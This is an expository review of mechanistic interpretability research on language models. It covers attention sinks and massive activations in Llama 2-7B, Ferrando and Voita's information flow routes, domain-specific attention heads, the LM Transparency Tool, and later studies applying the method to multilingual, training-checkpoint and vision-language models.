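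The pattern also appears when the period doesn't end a sentence, as with the period after "St" in a sentence that begins "For the second game in a row, St. Thomas". Ferrando and Voita suggest studying whether this leads the model to make mistakes.

A single attention map is weak evidence for a general claim, but Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found much the same thing by a different method in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They looked for unusually large numbers in the residual stream. In Llama 2-7B, these appear at only two tokens, the first token of the text and the first period or line break, and always in the same two coordinates of the vector. In one example, the four largest values were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2. In the layers after these values appear, attention concentrates on those two tokens.

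An attention sink is a token that draws heavy attention despite offering little content, like the separator token in BERT. The term comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also keep tokens' information from mixing too much. When they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the other tokens' vectors changed much more if they had removed the start-of-text marker. In Llama 3.1 405B, about 80% of heads put an average weight of at least 0.3 on the first token.

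The period in Llama 2-7B seems to act like whatever token comes first, so "acting as the start-of-text marker" may be slightly inaccurate. According to *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Llama 2's developers added the marker before cutting the training text into chunks, so the first token in each chunk was mostly random. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) notes that Llama 2 responds to the starting position and not to the marker. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) finds attention sinks at the first position even in models without such a marker.

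### How one early block produces the pattern

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how these large values appear and disappear in Llama 2-7B. The feed-forward block of the second layer produces them by amplifying one particular direction in its input, so a token whose vector points that way gets all the large values at once. The residual connection then carries them through the following layers, whose blocks typically add values a hundred to a thousand times smaller to the same coordinates. Near the end, the feed-forward block of the 31st layer cancels the large values by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign.

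This fits the importances that Ferrando and Voita measured. Suppose a period's vector has an ℓ1 norm of 1,000 without the large values, and a block adds an update of norm 50 with the same sign in every coordinate. The update's importance would be 50/1,050, about 0.048. If two coordinates hold another 4,000 between them, roughly the total of the two largest values in the example above, the update's importance falls to 50/5,050, just under the threshold of 0.01.

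The middle layers still write small updates at the first period, even though their importances are near zero. These updates have little effect while the large values are present, because normalisation divides the whole vector by its size, so later blocks receive nearly the same input every time. When the large values cancel, the small updates remain and make up a much larger part of the vector.

The importance formula can also fail for the cancelling block. If the values the block cancels add up to more than everything left in the vector, the block and the residual connection both have a proximity of zero, so their importances are undefined. Whether this happens depends on how large the rest of the vector is by the 31st layer.

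Ferrando and Voita cite Cancedda's *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) for the cause of the pattern. Cancedda worked mainly with the larger Llama 2-13B, where the feed-forward block of the fourth layer writes a large vector at the start-of-text marker. Almost all of this vector lies in what he calls the dark subspace, the 5% of directions that least influence the logits. Removing these signals only at the marker made the model's predictions much worse. He found a block with a similar tendency in the second layer of Llama 2-7B, where the other researchers located the source of the large values.

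Cancedda's evidence about tokens other than the marker is less clear. In Llama 2-13B, a few other tokens also attract a lot of attention, and their vectors contain more dark signals than usual in the upper two-thirds of the model. But these vectors have almost no similarity to the marker's, so he left open whether such tokens are additional sinks. Sun, Chen and colleagues found no large values at periods in that model. Ferrando and Voita's explanation of the period in Llama 2-7B is probably right, but it relies more on the work on massive activations than on Cancedda's results.

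Sun, Chen and colleagues also set the four large values in Llama 2-7B to zero in the layer where they first appear. The model's average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they instead set each value to its average over 100 texts, accuracy was 68.94%. The model depends on these values, but they contain almost nothing about the particular text. Because the experiment changed the values at the first token and the period together, it doesn't establish how much the model depends on the period alone.

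The period has this role only in some models. Sun, Chen and colleagues found large values only at the first token in GPT-2 and Llama 2-13B, but at several kinds of punctuation and words such as "and" in Llama 2-70B. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, found that Llama 3.1-8B uses only the start-of-text marker as a sink on ordinary prose. They suggest that training data may explain the difference. Llama 3.1 was trained on about 2.6 trillion tokens of code, compared with at most 0.16 trillion for Llama 2, and punctuation carries much more meaning in code.

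Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed the large values by changing how a model normalises its vectors, and the sinks remained. In such a model, the blocks at a sink's position could have ordinary importances, so the residual stream there wouldn't look untouched.

Using a period as a sink probably loses little information in most sentences. Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that models use such tokens as sinks because they mean little by themselves. In "St. Thomas", the token "St" still has its own vector, which later heads can use. The sink could cause mistakes in a text where the first period carries meaning that no neighbouring token has, such as a decimal point.

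### Heads for code, other languages and arithmetic

Ferrando and Voita next compared each component's average importance across different kinds of text, using 1,000 sentences or prompts of each kind. Besides C4, they used program code from a public collection, English, Russian, Italian and Spanish sentences from the translation benchmark FLORES-200, and addition and subtraction problems.

Heads that are unimportant on C4 can be highly important on other kinds of text. For example, the most important heads for addition are among the lowest-scoring on C4. The heads that stand out also differ between code, addition and non-English text.

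Addition and subtraction mostly share their important heads, but several heads are active for only one of the two. Ferrando and Voita think this finer division might be responsible for "reasoning" inside the model rather than just for processing a domain, though they leave that to future work. They found heads for non-English text in general, but none specific to Russian, Italian or Spanish. They guess that Llama 2's training data contained too little of each language for the model to develop separate heads.

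The last feed-forward block, which is very important on C4, matters much less on non-English text. On addition and subtraction, the importance of some feed-forward blocks falls to zero. Those blocks may still be active, because a block that only removes information from a vector also scores zero.

The experiment can't separate a domain from the tokens that occur in it. Ferrando and Voita had already found that importance depends strongly on whether a token is a function word, a number or a later piece of a word. Arithmetic problems consist largely of digits and symbols, code contains many brackets and line breaks, and Llama 2 tends to split Russian words into more pieces than English ones. A head that responds to digits anywhere would look like an addition head in this comparison. Comparing digits in addition problems with digits in news articles could rule that out. The contrast between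 addition and subtraction is more convincing, since both kinds of problem contain digits.

### Which words a head promotes

Importance measures how much a head writes, but not what it writes. To find out, Ferrando and Voita examined the combined matrix W_OV of several specialised heads, which turns a source token's vector into what the head adds at the target. Singular value decomposition, which ACC++ applies to the matrix for attention scores, splits this one into simple parts too:

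x W_OV = Σ_i (x · u_i) σ_i v_i

Here x is the source's vector after normalisation. For each pair of directions u_i and v_i, the head multiplies x's component along u_i by the strength σ_i and the attention weight, and writes that amount of v_i. Each head in Llama 2-7B has 128 such pairs.

Ferrando and Voita interpret an output direction v_i by multiplying it by the matrix that produces the logits and listing the tokens with the highest scores. Suppose x has a component of 3 along u_i, σ_i is 2 and the attention weight is 0.5. The head then adds 3v_i, since 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3. If the dot product of v_i with the output vector for "return" is 0.8, this adds 2.4 to the logit of "return", ignoring the final normalisation and any changes by later layers.

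These are some of the tokens they list, with the directions numbered from the strongest:

| Head | Type of text | Direction | Tokens among the highest-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 19, head 17 | Code | 4 | return, Returns, returning |
| Layer 19, head 17 | Code | 6 | function, functions, junit |
| Layer 17, head 25 | Code | 1 | filename, className, groupId |
| Layer 17, head 25 | Code | 2 | iOS, Xcode, iPhone |
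| Layer 17, head 25 | Code | 3 | java, JVM, Servlet |
| Layer 23, head 6 | Non-English | 1 | ры, 号, 会 |
| Layer 23, head 6 | Non-English | 2 | immagini, tout, pour |
| Layer 13, head 17 | Non-English | 2 | Indones, Malays, £ |
| Layer 13, head 17 | Non-English | 3 | Queensland, Sydney, bush |

The code heads fit their label well, which is useful evidence because it comes from the model's weights and not from the importance scores. The head in layer 23 also fits, since it promotes pieces of words in several languages and scripts. The head in layer 13 is harder to reconcile with the claim that these heads avoid English tokens. "Sydney", "Queensland" and "bush" suggest that this head is related to places, and it may be active on FLORES-200 because of what the sentences are about.

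The published lists cover ten of the 512 directions in four heads, and Ferrando and Voita don't say how they chose the ten. Even these lists contain some tokens with no obvious connection to the rest. The sign of a direction is arbitrary, because reversing both u_i and v_i leaves the matrix unchanged. When x has a negative component along u_i, the head lowers the listed tokens' scores instead of raising them. A list therefore identifies words that a head can affect, but finding out whether the head promotes them in real text requires running the model on that text.

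### Causal tests of specialised heads

Guo and colleagues ran the closest causal test of a domain-specific head in the same model. They call a head active when it adds a lot to the residual stream, and dormant when it puts its attention on a sink and adds almost nothing. In Llama 2-7B, the head they label layer 16, head 25 is dormant on Wikipedia text and active on code from GitHub. Setting its value vectors to zero made the model's predictions significantly worse on code and barely changed them on Wikipedia.

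This may be one of the code heads in the table. Guo and colleagues number layers and heads from 0. Ferrando and Voita don't state how they count, but if they number layers from 1 and heads from 0, their layer 17, head 25 is the same head. Listing the tokens that Guo and colleagues' head promotes would show whether the two match. Either way, the experiment confirms that Llama 2-7B has at least one head that matters for code and hardly at all for encyclopedic prose.

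It also suggests why the importance score can find such heads. A dormant head attends to a token with a small value vector, so it contributes little and its importance is low. When the head becomes active, its importance rises. Guo and colleagues found another head in the same layer that was more active on Wikipedia than on code. A third was active on some texts and dormant on others, with no difference between the two sources.

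Confirming one head doesn't validate the others. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026), a study of how models extract facts such as the IP address of a named computer, ranked neurons by how strongly their activity correlated with the information and by what happened when the researchers disabled them. The two rankings agreed on the responsible neuron in only one of five models. The study measured correlation rather than importance, and in neurons rather than heads, but a head's importance score could also fail to match the effect of disabling it.

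A head can also be important on a domain while making the predictions worse. Importance is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a head helps or hinders addition, for example. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) sorts heads into those that help with a task, interfere with it or are irrelevant to it. Removing the interfering heads raised the probability of the right answer.

The previous-token and subword-merging heads need their own test. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) has a suitable design. Removing the information about position that a group of heads writes raised the prediction loss by 0.0117. In the two controls, removing the same directions from other heads raised it by 0.0003, and removing random directions raised it by 0.0011. The loss rose most for tokens inside numbers and did not rise for tokens that continue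 a word.

If Ferrando and Voita are right about subword-merging heads, disabling those heads in Llama 2-7B should do the most damage at the later pieces of words and almost none at the beginnings. Their claims about code, arithmetic and non-English heads lead to equally clear predictions. A fair control would be to disable random heads from the same layers with similar importance on the same text.

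## The software and later studies that use the method

Ferrando and Voita's results for Llama 2 are averages over many sentences. Researchers can examine a single prediction with the LM Transparency Tool, built by Tufanov, Ferrando, Voita and a fourth colleague.

### Following one prediction through the tool

One of the examples that Tufanov and colleagues give is the sentence about the war that began in 1732, in OPT-125m. Examining a prediction like this takes five steps:

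1. Choose a model and enter the sentence. The tool runs the model once and records the residual stream before and after every block, each block's output, the separate terms in each head's output and the activity of the feed-forward neurons.
2. Draw the routes. Circles stand for the vectors in the residual stream, green lines for attention edges and purple squares for feed-forward blocks. Clicking the triangle above a token brings up the routes for the prediction made there.
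3. Select a green line to see which head contributed most to that connection and how important the other heads were.
4. Open a purple square to see which neurons in that feed-forward block contributed most.
5. Click a circle to project its vector onto the vocabulary. The tool multiplies the vector by the matrix that produces the logits and lists the tokens with the highest scores. It can do the same for whatever a block, head or neuron added.

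For each head, the tool displays a map of attention weights next to a map of contributions. The weights for each target token add up to 1, while the contributions add up to the head's importance. A head that attends mainly to short vectors therefore shows visible weights on the attention map but almost nothing on the contribution map.

In the 1732 example, the projection shows that the feed-forward block of layer 10 promotes numbers above 32. Hanna and colleagues had found feed-forward blocks with the same function in GPT-2 Small. Tufanov and colleagues write that the block causes the model to predict a later end year, but their only evidence is the projection, which gives the block's direct effect on the scores and leaves out what later layers do with its output. Testing the claim would require other software, because none of the functions they describe changes an activation and reruns the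 model.

### Which neurons contributed

The list of neurons adds detail that the original routes lack, because they keep each feed-forward block whole. Apart from a constant, a block's output is a sum with one term for each neuron:

feed-forward(x) = Σ_j a_j w_j

Here a_j is the activation of neuron j, and w_j is a vector learned in training, which the neuron multiplies by its activation and adds to the output. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 5 and the vector (0.1, 0), while another has an activation of 1 and the vector (3, 1). They add (0.5, 0) and (3, 1). Some earlier tools ranked neurons by activation, which would place the first neuron above the second, although the second contributes far more.

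This division applies only to the block's output, so the tool can show that a neuron promotes "45" after "1732", but not which part of the block's input activated it.

In another example from OPT-125m, neurons in layer 5 suppress the current input token, as Voita and other researchers had observed. A block that only erases information scores zero, so the tool would leave it out of the routes, and a user who opened only the visible blocks would miss it.

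*VISIT* (2023), an earlier tool by Katz and Belinkov, also draws a flow graph and projects its parts onto the vocabulary. On an IOI sentence, the heads with "Mary" among their top tokens were the name movers that Wang and colleagues had found. The graph also showed that the negative name mover in layer 10 took its content from the token "Mary". Katz and Belinkov write that their tool could speed up such research but doesn't replace the experiments. The same seems true of the LM Transparency Tool, although its importance scores help users decide where to look first.

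Tufanov and colleagues suggest using their software to find components that amplify biases, to check whether a model calculates or remembers the answer to a mathematical problem, and to compare the routes behind desired and undesired behaviour. They don't carry out any of these analyses.

### What "at scale" means in practice

Tufanov and colleagues tested their tool on models with up to 30 billion parameters. They designed it for a single machine and warn that it might not work with models too large to fit on one. The tool's reduced-precision setting uses two bytes per parameter, so the weights of a 30-billion-parameter model take up 60 GB.

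Long prompts also require a lot of memory and calculation. On a 100-token prompt, one layer of Llama 2-7B has 161,600 sub-edges, each a vector of 4,096 numbers. Storing them all would take about 1.3 GB at two bytes per number, and a 1,000-token prompt would take about 131 GB. A program could save memory by processing a few positions at a time, but it would still have to do the same amount of calculation. The sample configuration that Tufanov and colleagues print limits the user's text to 100 characters.

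The tool needs a model's weights and internal activations, so outsiders can't use it on models that companies offer only through an online service. By default, it supports GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2. Adding another model is easy if TransformerLens, a library for recording activations, already supports it. Otherwise, the user has to write code to make the model's activations available.

Development of the software seems to have stopped. SourcePulse's *llm-transparency-tool*, an undated entry in an index of open-source projects, rates the project inactive and says the code was last changed a year earlier. It also lists 1,237 GitHub stars and a licence that forbids commercial use. Hugging Face lists a public demo, *llm-transparency-tool-demo* (2024), as running.

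### The same task in English and Chinese

*The Same But Different* combines the routes with path patching to test whether models use the same components for the same grammatical task in two languages. The researchers gave BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, 50 IOI sentences in English and 50 in Chinese, and calculated how often each head appeared in the routes at τ = 0.03. The frequencies in the two languages had a correlation of 0.72. As a control, the researchers compared English IOI with an English past-tense task and found a correlation of 0.48.

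The routes therefore provided the evidence that the same heads are active in both languages. The researchers used path patching and the tests Wang and colleagues had designed for IOI to find out what those heads do. Most had the same functions in English and Chinese.

The past-tense task shows more clearly why a method without contrastive prompts can be useful. An English prompt has the form "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", which the model should complete with "walked". Chinese verbs don't change with tense, so path patching has no matching pair of Chinese prompts to use. Information flow routes can be traced in both languages. In Qwen2-0.5B, another multilingual model, head 19.4 appeared often in the routes for English but rarely in those for Chinese, while head 21.3 appeared often in both.

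But the routes weren't what singled out these two heads. The researchers identified head 19.4, along with 19.5, by path patching on the English prompts. They found 21.3 and two similar heads by measuring how strongly each head's output promoted verbs. The routes added the comparison with Chinese, and the researchers then disabled the heads to test their effects:

| Disabled heads | Effect in English | Effect in Chinese |
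|---|---|---|
| 19.4 and 19.5 | Correct verb stays at about the same rank; present-tense forms rise by 83 places on average | Correct verb rises by about 5 places |
| 21.3, 21.4 and 21.13 | Past-tense verbs fall by 142 places on average and present-tense verbs by 221 | Verbs fall by 202 places on average |

The researchers conclude that the second group copies the verb in both languages, while the first suppresses the present tense in English. Head 19.4 also illustrates the difference between importance and necessity, since it appears often in the English routes but removing it has little effect on the model's prediction of the correct answer.

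Disabling the feed-forward blocks in the last four layers reduced the model's accuracy in English from 97% to 47%. Accuracy here means preferring the right verb form to the wrong one, so guessing would score about 50%. In Chinese, the share of prompts on which the right verb was the model's top answer fell only from 25% to 24%.

Given the low Chinese score, some heads in the later layers may be missing from the Chinese routes because the model usually fails at the task, not because Chinese lacks tense endings. Recalculating the frequencies on only the prompts the model gets right would help separate the two explanations.

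### Components that appear on every prompt

Many of the heads that BLOOM used for both IOI and the English past-tense task also appeared in its routes for Chinese IOI. The researchers suspect that these heads perform general functions used in many tasks, which fits their complaint that the routes include too many generic components.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) reports the same problem with UNPACK, another attribution method that needs only one forward pass. Components in the first layer of GPT-2 Small received high credit whether or not the prompt contained the IOI task. Chen and colleagues then counted how often each component appeared among the sources of known circuit connections, both on IOI sentences and on matched sentences without the task. Without the task, the circuit's components in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often.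 Other components appeared at most 19 points less often, and those in the first layer hardly changed.

A control prompt therefore seems necessary to tell task-specific components from generic ones, even when the tracing itself doesn't need one.

UNPACK traces credit from the logit of a chosen word through queries and keys as well as values. On 100 IOI prompts, the S-inhibition heads always appeared among the sources of the name movers' queries, and their median rank was first. The information flow graph can't show this connection because it holds attention weights constant. Chen and colleagues used the routes only as a comparison for scoring input tokens.

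### Following components through training

Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) relied on the routes much more heavily in *Time Course MechInterp*. They studied OLMo-7B, whose developers published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved throughout its training. They tested 40 of these checkpoints, from step 5,000 to step 200,000, and the finished model, each on 160 facts such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa".

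At every token of every sentence, they traced the routes and gave each head or feed-forward block a 1 if it was in them and a 0 if it wasn't. They then averaged these values over different sets of tokens to assign roles:

- A **general** component has a high average over all the tokens in all the sentences.
- An **entity** component has a high average over the tokens of the subject and the answer, such as "Canada" and "Ottawa".
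- A **relation-answer** component has a high average over the answers for one type of fact, such as capital cities.
- A **fact-answer** component has a high average over the answer to one particular fact.

A component that qualified for several roles received the broadest one. A high average meant more than 0.1 for heads and more than 0.9 for feed-forward blocks. Hakimi and colleagues use the same symbol for these limits and for the minimum importance of an edge, so it is unclear which threshold they used to extract the routes.

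Between the first checkpoint and the finished model, the number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. General heads increased from 94 to 233, relation-answer heads from 8 to 78 and fact-answer heads from 11 to 99. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that the model first relies on general heads and later develops specialised ones. General heads mostly kept their role, while fact-answer heads changed often.

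The study illustrates the turnover among fact-answer heads by comparing the finished model with the last checkpoint before it. Of the heads that had this role in either version, only 20% had it in both. But the checkpoint is from step 200,000 and the finished model is from step 651,581. More than two-thirds of the training happened between them, so the low overlap doesn't show that heads were still changing rapidly near the end.

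The definitions may also explain some of the turnover. For a one-token answer, a head can qualify as fact-answer because of a single edge just above the threshold, so a tiny change in that edge's importance can change whether the head qualifies. A general head's score is an average over every token of 160 sentences, so it will be steadier.

Feed-forward blocks mostly kept general roles. Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge that this could be because they treated each block's thousands of neurons as one component, which makes it more likely that some part of the block is useful on any given token.

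All of these findings about components come from the routes, and no intervention supports them. Hakimi and colleagues say that patching 40 checkpoints of a model this size would require too much computation. Tracing the routes and the rest of the analysis took about 24 hours on eight GPUs. Disabling a sample of heads at two or three checkpoints would take far less computation than patching all 40 checkpoints, and would show whether the changes in role correspond to changes in what the model's predictions depend on.

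Hakimi and colleagues left out the Pythia models because, they say, the method cannot trace routes through attention and feed-forward blocks that run in parallel. Its current graph is built for blocks that run one after the other. But each Pythia layer adds both blocks' outputs to the residual stream, so it should be possible to score the attention heads, the feed-forward block and the residual connection together at a single node.

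### Images and written reasoning

In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared information flow routes with other methods on Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model that takes images as well as text and writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each method ranked the input tokens, including image patches, by how much they supported the model's response. The researchers then removed the tokens in rank order and measured how quickly the probability of that response fell. They also restored them in the same order and measured how quickly the probability recovered.

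These are averages over six sets of visual questions, with image and text tokens in one ranking. VTRACE is Yuan and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Removing tokens (lower is better) | Restoring tokens (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Information flow routes | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| AttnLRP | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| VTRACE | 0.18 | 0.61 |

In one example, the model correctly counted two dogs in a picture, but none of the ten tokens that ranked highest according to the routes came from the image. Many were punctuation, words from the question or the letters of the answer options.

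Yuan and colleagues give two reasons for such results. Text tokens tend to get higher scores than image patches, and the routes don't fully account for the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Suppose the model writes "badge" while describing a picture of a police officer, and later uses that word to reach its answer. The routes for the answer can lead back to the token "badge", but they treat it as part of the input. Explaining why the model wrote "badge" requires another trace, starting from the prediction of that word.

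VTRACE combines such steps. If W contains the direct contributions between all pairs of tokens, the total contributions are

R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + …

W² covers paths through one intermediate token, W³ covers paths through two, and γ sets the weight given to longer paths. For example, suppose the answer receives 0.1 directly from an image patch and 0.5 from "badge", which received 0.6 from the same patch. With γ = 1, the patch's total is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4.

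In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the patch that showed an officer's cap ranked 164th out of 176 by direct contributions. It rose to 51st when they followed only the strongest path and to second when they included all paths. Without the indirect paths, VTRACE's average score for restoring tokens fell from 0.61 to 0.47, below the score for the routes. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from following the written reasoning rather than from a better measure of direct contributions.

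Researchers could extend the routes in a similar way. A single forward pass over the finished response computes the vectors behind every word the model wrote, so they could trace each word back and join the results. The comparison tested only how well the methods rank input tokens, so it is still unknown whether the routes identify the right heads in a model like this.
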